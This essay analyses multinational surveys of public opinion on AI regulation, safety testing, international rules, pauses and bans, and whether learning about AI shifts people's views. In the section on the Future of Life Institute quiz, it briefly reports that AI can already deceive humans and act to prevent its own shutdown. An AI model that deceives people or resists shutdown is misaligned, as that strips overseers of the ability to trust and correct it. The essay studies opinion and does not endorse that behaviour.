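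Another online survey, from early 2025, covered 13,515 internet users in 16 countries. Hampson, Samson and Simpson (2025), in *Ipsos Global Survey*, report that a clear majority wanted governments to regulate the development and use of AI. Support was strongest in "Africa and the Middle East", where people were also the most positive about AI's benefits. That label is too broad, because Kenya and South Africa are the only countries from either region on the country list in Ipsos' *Public Attitudes on Digital Governance* (2025).

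Hampson and colleagues see no contradiction between liking AI and wanting rules for it. They compare AI regulation to traffic laws, which allowed cars to become common. That explanation is plausible, though the result doesn't prove it. If it is right, Kenyans who support regulation may want AI they can safely use more often, and advocates can't count them as supporters of a slowdown.

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, report a December 2025 survey of 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. On average, people in each country agreed that AI requires regulation. Agreement was highest in China, Britain and the United States, and lowest in South Africa and India.

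South Africa belongs to the most supportive region in one survey and is near the bottom in the other. Kenya may have raised the regional figure, and the surveys differed in their questions and in the other countries they covered. Relying on either ranking would be unwise, but both surveys found broad support for regulation, including in countries where people are hopeful about AI.

The best multi-country evidence on safety testing is a three-year-old online survey of about 10,000 people in Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. The British government paid the polling firm Deltapoll to run it in October 2023, shortly before hosting an international AI safety summit. According to the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation's *International survey of public opinion on AI safety*, the share who agreed that independent experts should test powerful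 AI ranged from 59% in Japan to 76% in Britain and Singapore. Support for a government-backed institute to evaluate powerful AI ranged from 51% in Japan to 65% in Italy.

Optimism about AI didn't reduce support for testing. In Italy, Singapore and South Korea, more people thought AI's benefits outweighed its risks than thought the opposite. Singapore tied for the highest support for independent tests, and Italy had the highest support for an institute. Japan, where more people thought the risks outweighed the benefits, had the lowest support for both. This weakens the critics' premise that people who are optimistic about AI don't want what safety advocates want, at least on testing.

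Deltapoll also asked whether people agreed with the 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. South Koreans were the most likely to agree, at 56%, and Germans the least likely, at 40%. No more than 13% disagreed in any country, which means many Germans must have taken neither side.

These questions were easy to agree with because they described a precaution without mentioning its cost or what should happen to a system that fails testing. Advocates who want governments to block the release of unsafe models need evidence of what people think should happen to those systems. The survey also covered only nine rich countries, so it didn't measure support for testing in India, Nigeria or Brazil.

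### International rules

Many safety advocates want international rules because a company that faces strict laws in one country could move its work to another. Gillespie and colleagues found that a clear majority in each of the 47 countries they surveyed supported international law and regulation on AI. This is the broadest support for any policy the advocates propose. But respondents could endorse both national and international rules, so the result doesn't show which they would choose if the two conflicted.

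Lundgren and Tallberg tested this with a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between packages whose features vary at random. Each respondent saw nine pairs of proposals for regulating AI, three each on the workplace, policing and warfare. Every proposal had three features:

- its goal was either to strengthen people's safety against AI harms or to strengthen technological innovation
- its makers were either government authorities or technology firms
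- it applied at either the national or the international level

Respondents chose one proposal from each pair, making about 128,000 choices in total. Because the features varied at random, the researchers could compare how often people chose proposals with and without a given feature while the other differences averaged out. Someone who cared only about safety would choose the safety proposal whenever the two goals differed, regardless of who made the rules. The table shows which differences were statistically significant.

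| Country | Safety or innovation | Governments or technology firms | International or national |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | Safety | Firms, slightly | International |
| China | No clear preference | Governments | National |
| Germany | Safety | Governments | International |
| India | Safety, modestly | No clear preference | International |
| South Africa | Safety | No clear preference | International |
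| United Kingdom | Safety | Governments | International |
| United States | Safety | Governments | No clear preference |

Of the seven countries, only China and the United States did not show a public preference for international rules. This is a problem for advocates, because a treaty on advanced AI would most need the agreement of these two leading AI powers. But it doesn't mean that Chinese or American people oppose a treaty. Across the seven countries, even proposals with the less popular features received average ratings on the supportive side of the scale. Most Chinese respondents in the 47-country study welcomed international rules, which is compatible with preferring national ones when both are available.

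The preference for international rules was also small. Overall, people chose international proposals about 3 percentage points more often than national ones. The gap was larger for military AI, perhaps because one country's weapons are an obvious danger to others.

### When safety has a cost

In the same experiment, people chose safety proposals 12 points more often than innovation proposals. That understates the preference a little, because about 43% of pairs offered the same goal twice, and the goal couldn't affect those choices. The whole gap comes from the other 57% of pairs, where it must have been about

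12 / 0.57 ≈ 21 points,

or roughly 60% for safety and 40% for innovation. The same calculation gives about 53% to 47% for international over national rules.

Three fifths is a solid majority, but much smaller than the majorities in polls that mention no trade-off. Lundgren and Tallberg write that people in all seven countries preferred safety. That claim is too strong for China, where a gap at least as large as the one they found would occur by chance about 7% of the time if people had no preference.

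The experiment also provides little evidence of what people think about superintelligence. Its introductions covered matters such as job losses, surveillance and autonomous weapons, so participants probably took "safety" to mean protection from those. Every proposal was some form of regulation, so participants could not choose to leave AI unregulated or to stop its development.

Lundgren and Tallberg recruited people through online panels, with quotas for age, gender and education, but the panels may still have distorted the results. More educated and richer respondents were more likely to agree that AI requires regulation, so a panel with too many of them would overstate public support for it. Such a panel would also understate the public's preference for safety over innovation, because that preference was weaker among people with high education, high incomes and professional jobs.

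In its *European Political Monthly* survey, YouGov asked people more directly whether they would accept slower progress. In France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Poland, Romania and Spain, between 55% and 73% said effective regulation was more important "even if this slows down the development of AI", while 11% to 20% preferred free development with less regulation. English, Posthofen and colleagues report larger majorities for regulation in Britain (78%) and Australia (76%) in *Public adoption, sentiment, feelings and regulatory demands on AI, big tech*.

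This is good evidence that Westerners don't value fast AI progress over regulation. But a slower pace isn't much of a sacrifice for someone who already thinks AI is moving too fast. YouGov also called the regulations "effective", which assumes they would work. It didn't mention that people might pay more for services, earn less or wait longer for a medical treatment.

The survey that Ipsos conducted for Google in autumn 2025 produced nearly the opposite result. People had to choose between advancing science, medicine and other fields through AI innovation and protecting industries through regulation. Stanford HAI reports that 58% chose innovation and 41% chose regulation. YouGov asked its own question in several of the same countries in the second half of 2025, and English and colleagues give the figures for five of them:

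| Country | Chose regulation over free development (YouGov) | Chose regulation over advances in science and medicine (Google) |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 78% | 46% |
| Australia | 76% | 48% |
| Spain | 73% | 46% |
| United States | 71% | 44% |
| Germany | 59% | 37% |

Support for regulation was 22 to 32 points lower in Google's survey. Unsure respondents can't explain the gap, because YouGov didn't count them as supporters of regulation. Two differences in the questions probably matter more. Google's question named something people would hate to lose, such as a medical advance, while YouGov's referred only to the development of AI. Google's question also described regulation as a way to protect industries rather than to control AI. Someone who wants companies to test AI for dangerous abilities, but doesn't want to shield taxi firms from competition, might well choose science and medicine.

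Google would benefit from lighter regulation, and its question left out the strongest reason to regulate. But opponents of a safety law will talk about cures rather than the "development of AI", which is one more reason to expect advocates to lose some of their majority during a campaign. The two surveys can't show how much they would lose, because the questions differed in both the benefit and the purpose of regulation they described.

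The Google results also don't divide neatly between rich and poor countries. Nigerians were the most likely to choose innovation, at 71%, with South Koreans close behind at 70%. India (54%), South Africa (53%) and Ireland (52%) were the only countries where a majority chose regulation. Indians may have been thinking of their own jobs when they read about protecting industries, which would make their answer closer to Orembo's concerns than to those of safety advocates.

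English and colleagues also asked whether governments should enforce rules on big technology companies at the risk of annoying US president Donald Trump, or soften the rules to improve relations with him. Britons chose enforcement by 75% to 9%, Germans by 64% to 11%, and Romanians by a narrower 43% to 29%. These results are hard to interpret because some people may have seen annoying an unpopular president as a benefit. English and colleagues acknowledge that Trump's unpopularity probably contributed.

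None of these questions included one of the most common arguments against slowing down, that a rival country might get ahead. Respondents in most of the seven EU countries in YouGov's survey tended to see European technology firms as inferior to Chinese ones, yet majorities there still put regulation first. In 11 of the 15 countries in Public First's poll, a clear majority believed that China was ahead of the United States in AI, according to The Next Web's *The world thinks China is winning the AI race*. That belief could make Americans less willing to accept a slowdown that binds only American companies, or more willing to negotiate one that binds both countries. Pollsters would have to ask about each kind of slowdown separately to find out.

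### Whom people trust to act

People may want a rule but doubt that anyone will enforce it properly. Poushter and colleagues asked people in 25 countries in early 2025 whom they trusted to regulate AI effectively. A median of 53% trusted the European Union, 37% the United States and 27% China. Most people trusted their own country, but the share ranged from 22% in Greece to 89% in India.

The 89% of Indian adults who expressed trust in India to regulate AI can't all have been judging its AI policy. In the same survey, 35% of Indian adults had heard or read nothing about AI. Only 11% did not express trust, so at least 24% trusted India to regulate something they had heard or read nothing about. They were probably expressing confidence in India or its government in general.

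Poushter and colleagues found that people's trust in the EU, the United States and China to regulate AI closely followed their overall opinions of them. Indonesians and South Africans, who view China more favourably than the United States, were also more likely to trust China on AI. Pew Research Center (2025) found that 53% of Australians on the political right trusted the United States to regulate AI, compared with 15% of those on the left. Supporters of right-wing populist parties in Europe, such as Reform UK and France's National Rally, also trusted the United States more than other people did.

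Ipsos asked a similar question about people's own governments in 30 countries, and Stanford HAI reports that an average of 54% trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly. The United States had the lowest figure, at 31%, just below Japan (32%) and Hungary (33%). The four highest figures were all in Southeast Asia, with Singapore first at 81%, followed by Indonesia, Malaysia and Thailand. A chart description on Stanford HAI's website gives 91% for Singapore, but this is almost certainly an error, since the text, the highlights and the chart in the full report all give 81%.

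Ipsos's American figure of 31% is well below Pew's 44%, although the two surveys took place within days of each other in spring 2025. Ipsos asked about regulating "responsibly" and Pew about regulating "effectively", and someone might think a government can enforce rules but doubt that it will choose good ones. The samples also differed, since Pew recruited its American panel at random. The gap is wider in India, where Ipsos found 65% and Pew found 89%. Ipsos surveyed Indians online, and its figure may be lower because Indians who are online and follow the news are more critical of their government.

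Ipsos (2025) suggests that low trust in government could help explain why Americans are so nervous about AI, and notes that many of the most excited countries also have high trust. But people's feelings about AI could also affect their trust in government, or people who are satisfied with their country's direction may be more positive about both government and AI. Japan doesn't fit the explanation well, because the Japanese have little trust in their government's regulation of AI but aren't especially nervous about it.

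Low trust in government doesn't seem to reduce demand for AI regulation. Lundgren and Tallberg found no link between trust in government and agreement that AI requires regulation. Americans preferred to have governments rather than technology firms make the rules, despite their low opinion of the federal government. Stanford HAI describes a 2025 survey of all 50 US states in which 41% feared that federal regulation of AI would not go far enough and 27% feared that it would go too far. Many Americans apparently distrust the government but distrust companies more, or want stricter rules because they expect weak enforcement.

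In India, where trust is very high, people in the experiment had no clear preference between governments and firms, perhaps because they trust both. Gillespie and colleagues found that people in emerging economies were more confident than people in rich countries that industry would develop AI in the public interest. People in Brazil and South Africa may also be more open to company-made rules because, as Lundgren and Tallberg suggest, people turn to private bodies where the state is less able to govern complex technologies. Whatever the reason, advocates who argue that companies can't be left to regulate themselves start with less public agreement in Brazil and South Africa than in the UK.

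Lack of trust is a particular problem for international rules. *Trust as a Strategic Asset* (2025), a report from the Singaporean research institute RSIS, found that people there trusted their own government, universities and armed forces to oversee AI, but had little confidence in international organisations, the United States or China. Dreksler and colleagues' review of earlier polls found general support for international governance, but low to middling trust in the governments and companies that would carry it out. Countries sign arms treaties even with rivals they distrust, and use inspections for that reason. Pollsters have mostly asked about "international regulation" without saying who would write it or check compliance, and naming a body might change the answers a lot.

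### A slower pace, a pause or a ban

Of the questions in these multi-country surveys, YouGov's question about slowing AI development comes closest to the advocates' stricter demands. It measures whether people would tolerate a slowdown as a side effect of regulation, which is weaker than wanting one. Majorities in the United States and Australia have also told pollsters that AI is moving too fast, but people can think that without wanting a law to slow it down.

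The main figure on support for a pause comes from the Future of Life Institute's *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI*, which puts it at 64% of American adults. Advocates also have polls from the United States and Britain showing support for a ban. Each of these polls covers one country, and none measures opinion in Asia, Africa or Latin America.

In 2026 the pollster Mandate surveyed nearly 14,000 people in the United States, Britain and seven European countries. A commentary on the results in Social Europe, a political magazine, concludes that people want "rules, not bans" and warns progressive parties that a total ban would be "bad politics". It gives percentages for how people feel about AI but none for rules or bans, so readers can't tell how many people rejected a ban or whether Mandate asked about one. It also doesn't distinguish a ban on AI in general from a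 ban on superintelligence. People who use a chatbot every week have an obvious reason to oppose a general ban but could still support a ban on superintelligence, as 60% of Britons did in ControlAI's poll.

The commentary usefully distinguishes the English-speaking countries from continental Europe. Half of Americans and 46% of Britons told Mandate that AI's effects on society were already negative, compared with 35% of continental Europeans. In Germany, France, Poland, Italy and Hungary, more than 40% gave a neutral answer or said they didn't know. The commentary argues that Americans and Britons want to restrain a technology they consider harmful, while continental Europeans want rules for one they haven't yet judged. If so, majority support for "regulation" could turn into support for a pause in the US and Britain but not in continental Europe.

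The closest evidence from outside the West is about people's fears rather than the policies they support. Loss of control was among the most common worries in Public First's poll, which included seven emerging economies, but Zhang and Johnson don't report whether this worry made people want to slow development. Hampson and colleagues found that confidence in AI fell when people heard terms such as "superintelligence", which suggests that questions about ordinary AI are a poor guide to what people would say about a ban. However, their article doesn't break down that drop by country.

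Polls about regulation can't show how many people would support a ban. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, American voters overwhelmingly preferred safety rules to no regulation, but only about one in five preferred a ban to those rules. The large majorities for regulation in India and Kenya could likewise coexist with strong support for a ban on superintelligence or with almost none.

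## Whether learning more about AI brings people closer to the advocates

Learning more about AI affects people's worry in different ways. People who went to hear a leading advocate argue that AI could cause extinction left more worried, while people who spent a weekend discussing chatbots with experts left more positive about AI. In one American survey, people who knew more about AI's abilities wanted tighter limits on superhuman AI, but the survey doesn't show that knowledge changed their minds. If many opinions are as unsettled as Converse's work suggests, which way people's views shift as they learn may matter more than what they tell pollsters today.

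### Growing worry in the United States

Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) gives the share of Americans who were more concerned than excited about AI in each of six surveys:

| Year | Ages 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65 and over | All adults |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 31% | 34% | 41% | 43% | 37% |
| 2022 | 29% | 34% | 43% | 45% | 38% |
| 2023 | 42% | 48% | 59% | 61% | 52% |
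| 2024 | 39% | 47% | 56% | 59% | 51% |
| 2025 | 47% | 48% | 52% | 56% | 50% |
| 2026 | 55% | 51% | 47% | 59% | 52% |

Nearly all of the overall rise came between December 2022, just after ChatGPT's release, and August 2023. Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026) shows that Pew changed the question's wording after 2021, but the result barely moved then, so the new wording can't explain the later jump.

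Overall concern has hardly changed since 2023 because a 13-point rise among adults under 30 offset a 12-point fall among those aged 50 to 64. The fall continued through three surveys in a row, so chance probably doesn't explain all of it.

Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that 70% of Americans considered themselves somewhat or extremely knowledgeable about AI, up from 64% in 2024. The share who thought AI did more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026. The recent rise is weak evidence that learning about AI made Americans more sceptical, because it only returned scepticism to roughly its 2023 level. Respondents also rated their own knowledge, and someone who uses a chatbot every day may feel knowledgeable without having learned anything about AI's risks.

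The change is much clearer among young people. In Gallup's surveys, the share of adults under 30 who thought AI did more harm than good rose from 27% in 2024 to 47% in 2026. Worry about jobs seems to be a large part of the reason. Over the same two years, the share of under-30s who told Pew that AI would reduce the number of American jobs rose from 61% to 73%. Advocates can fairly say that young Americans are turning against AI, but these surveys don't show that young people are worried about humans losing control of it.

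Other countries have not simply followed the United States. Ipsos found that attitudes across 32 countries had shifted little since a sudden change between its 2022 and 2023 surveys. According to Stanford HAI, people in many of the 30 countries in Ipsos' 2025 survey had become more likely since 2022 to say that AI's benefits outweighed its drawbacks. But the shift among young people does seem to be spreading. APN's *Люди по всему миру рассказали, чего они ожидают от ИИ* (2026), a Russian summary of Pew's 37-country survey, says young people account for the recent growth in concern, especially in Poland, Sweden, Brazil, Japan and Australia.

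### Why comparing countries can mislead

Within many countries in Pew's 2025 survey, concern about AI was more common among people with less education or less time online. In Greece, 20% of those who were online almost constantly were mainly concerned, compared with 52% of everyone else. Yet across countries, concern is more widespread in rich ones, where awareness of AI is higher.

As with daily use of AI, both patterns can hold at once. In these invented figures, the last row shows what would happen if the poor country caught up in awareness:

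| | Have heard a lot about AI | Worried, among those people | Worried, among everyone else | Worried, all adults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rich country | 60% | 40% | 60% | 48% |
| Poor country | 10% | 20% | 30% | 29% |
| Poor country, if 60% had heard a lot | 60% | 20% | 30% | 24% |

If awareness rose in the poor country and each group's level of worry stayed the same, worry there would fall from 29% to 24%, even though the national totals make it look as if information causes worry. Drawing conclusions about individuals from averages for whole countries is called the ecological fallacy.

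Something else must make both groups in the rich country more worried. Perhaps more people there have office jobs that AI could do, or the news is more alarming.

The pattern within countries doesn't prove that knowledge calms people either. People who already like technology probably read more about AI. If that alone explains why informed people are calmer, teaching everyone else about AI would change nobody's mind, and worry in the poor country would stay at 29%. The American trend has a similar weakness, because many things besides people's knowledge changed between 2021 and 2026.

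Even the finding that people in rich countries worry more depends on the question asked. As Southern reported, people in high-income countries were more likely to tell Pew that AI would reduce employment. But The Express Tribune's *AI job fears vary across regions* reports a survey that found net concern about losing jobs to AI of +7 in low-income economies and −20 in high-income ones. The Philippines scored highest, at +61, while Sweden scored −44. The article links this fear to financial insecurity. Swedes may expect AI to eliminate jobs and still feel they could cope with losing their own.

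### Knowledge and support for strict rules

The Future of Life Institute's 2025 survey measured knowledge of AI with a quiz instead of relying only on how people rated themselves. Bryson Gillette asked respondents what AI can already do, then sorted them by how many of 16 answers they got right.

| | Low score (0–7) | Moderate score (8–11) | High score (12–16) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of respondents | 15% | 61% | 24% |
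| Wanted superhuman AI never, or only once it is safe | 49% | 64% | 72% |
| Wanted development to continue as normal or go faster | 23% | 15% | 13% |
| Called human extinction a good reason not to build it | 48% | 65% | 79% |

These gaps are far too large to be due to chance. High scorers were also not simply hostile to technology, since 91% of them called curing diseases a good reason to build expert-level AI, compared with 68% of low scorers.

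But the quiz partly measured alarm about AI, because it asked whether AI can already deceive humans and whether it can act to prevent its own shutdown, and the correct answer to both was yes. People who believe both have an obvious reason to want strict limits, so the choice of questions accounts for some of the link between knowledge and caution. Age could also explain part of the link, since nearly half of the high scorers were 55 or older, low scorers were disproportionately young, and older people were more likely to oppose superhuman AI regardless of how much they knew about AI.

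The result was nearly the opposite when people rated their own knowledge. Unrestricted development had the support of 46% of those who claimed advanced or expert knowledge and 52% of people who worked in AI or machine learning. Support among low scorers was nearly as high, at 39%. Some self-described experts may have overestimated what they knew. Others may have known a lot but had careers that depended on AI, or judged the dangers to be smaller than campaigners say.

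The survey also gives little reason to think that knowledge leads people to the advocates' stricter demands. The three most popular approaches among high scorers were to regulate AI like pharmaceuticals, to develop it slowly under heavy regulation, and to regulate it like software. An immediate pause came second among low scorers but wasn't in the high scorers' top three. Respondents could support several approaches, so many high scorers may still have supported a pause. But on this evidence, advocates who want something like drug approval for AI companies have a better claim to informed people's support than those who want to stop development now.

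### An evening at Harvard

Questioning the same people before and after they learn something is a better way to measure the effect of learning. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of this kind, conducted at a public talk at Harvard University on 11 March 2026. Nate Soares, who spoke for about 13 minutes, is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the dangers of advanced AI, and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, a physicist at Harvard, then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions at the end.

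About 180 people came, and 89 completed both surveys. Those 89 estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or permanently disempower humanity if companies developed it largely unimpeded. Their median estimate rose from 50% to 70%.

The 20-point rise in the median makes the effect look larger than it was. Respondents chose from seven ranges, such as 40–60% and 60–80%, and the median rose that much because the middle respondent moved up one range. The mean rose by only 6 points, from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most of the 89 respondents (54) didn't change their answer, while 29 raised their estimate and 6 lowered it.

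The 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject changed their estimates the most. Nine raised them, nobody lowered them, and the average increase was 12 points. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimates, and two lowered them. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that ten people are too few to show that experts respond differently.

The audience was not representative of the general public. Before the talk, 93% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of American voters in a 2023 poll and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in 2024. Some people may also have felt pressure to agree with the speaker, though the survey was anonymous. There was no later survey to show whether the change lasted.

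The increase in people's estimates may not last. If hearing these arguments raised estimates permanently, people who already knew them well should have arrived with higher estimates than the newcomers. Kestin and Soares found no significant difference between the two groups. The effect of a persuasive talk may fade, or the newcomers may have been unusually anxious, since they had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title.

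### A weekend of discussion

Unlike the Harvard event, Stanford University's forums had experts who disagreed and a comparison group. They used deliberative polling, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed in the 1980s. Organisers survey a sample of the public, give participants balanced briefing material and time to question experts, then survey them again. *DeliberationBench* (2026) describes the goal as revealing what a representative group would think if it had the time and resources to consider an issue properly, and notes that average opinions often change substantially during such events.

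*Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) reports on a forum that Stanford ran with Meta in October 2023. Over a weekend, 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States met by video in small groups. They discussed 38 proposals about how chatbots should treat their users and questioned panels of experts. Another 1,108 people answered the surveys without joining the discussions.

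The share of participants who thought AI had a positive impact rose in all four countries, from 50% to 54% in the United States, from 56% to 61% in Germany, from 66% to 75% in Spain and from 78% to 82% in Brazil.

They also became stricter about consent. Compared with people who didn't deliberate, participants in Brazil, Spain and the United States turned against letting chatbots use past conversations without telling the user. They became more supportive of the practice if users knew about it and could delete the conversations. So people can grow fonder of a technology and still want tighter rules for it. This fits the surveys, where people in optimistic countries supported safety testing.

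Not all of these changes came from the discussions, since opinions also moved among people who did not take part. In the United States, for example, they became less willing to let a chatbot assistant say things that some people find offensive. Chang and colleagues subtracted the comparison group's changes from those of participants. That left 11 statistically significant shifts in Spain but only four in the United States, when about two would appear by chance across 38 proposals. Their figures on AI's positive impact cover only participants, so some of that rise might have happened anyway. Many participants also tried a chatbot for the first time around the event, and using one may have changed their views more than the arguments did.

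Alice Siu, who helps lead the Stanford lab, said in Stanford CDDRL's *Navigating the Future of AI* that the positive shift was especially notable among people who had been unfamiliar with AI. Newcomers' views also shifted the most at Harvard, but towards greater fear. The most likely explanation is that people who know little about a subject are easier to sway in either direction. Soares told his audience that AI could kill everyone, while the Stanford agenda covered privacy, offensive jokes and romantic relationships with chatbots. None of the Stanford proposals dealt with superintelligence or a slowdown, so the forum can't show what people would think after a weekend discussing the advocates' main concerns.

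The participants were not typical either. YouGov interviewed about 16,000 members of its online panels, and only about one in ten of them took part in the forum. Chang and colleagues weighted the results by age, sex and education and call them generalisable to each country's population. But this weighting can't correct for an unusual interest in AI, and about 60% of participants had already used ChatGPT or a similar chatbot less than a year after ChatGPT came out. Meta, which makes AI products, helped design the forum and chose the countries, although an advisory committee checked the briefing material.

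Stanford and Meta held another forum in October 2024, in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey. It had nearly 900 participants and a comparison group of 1,033, according to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (2025). Stanford CDDRL's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI* reports that belief in AI's benefits rose considerably in several of the countries. Participants also wanted AI agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf, to be open about what they were doing.

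This is the best evidence that learning about everyday AI doesn't turn people outside the West against it. But large majorities of the participants had already used AI, while Pew found a few months later that about a third of adults in India, Nigeria and South Africa had never heard of it. The discussions took place in English, Hindi, Turkish and Arabic, which would have excluded many Nigerians and South Africans who don't speak English well.

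A smaller forum in November 2025 dealt somewhat more directly with human control. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026) reports that 503 people in India and the United States were wary of using agents for risky medical or financial tasks. They were more open to agents acting independently if a person had to give final approval. Safety advocates would welcome that condition, but approving an agent's bank transfer is very different from being able to shut down a superintelligence.

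### The Global Dialogues

The broadest project of this kind is the Global Dialogues, which the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project runs online. An AI-assisted system asks participants for their opinions and their reasons. The non-profit's *How the World Lives with AI* covers seven rounds with more than 6,000 people in 70 countries. In a reply to a reader, the Collective Intelligence Project said that one round surveyed about 1,000 people from around 70 countries, which averages about 14 people per country, far too few to draw conclusions about any one of them.

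Among participants, 53% expected AI to improve community well-being and 23% expected it to worsen it, while 28% expected AI to improve the availability of good jobs and 55% expected a decline. The project concludes that the more people use AI, the more they fear its effect on the economy. If so, experience with AI might make people more critical of it, but the figures in the summary are totals for all participants and don't compare heavy users with light ones.

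The project also publishes one set of answers per round rather than answers from before and after the discussion, so its results can show trends between rounds but not whether taking part changed anyone's mind. The Collective Intelligence Project's *A global snapshot of trust and AI* reports that between March and August 2025, slightly more people in each round agreed that AI could make better decisions for them than their government representatives. That trend would worry advocates who fear that people will hand too much power to machines, but with only about 1,000 people in each round, a slight rise could easily be due to chance.
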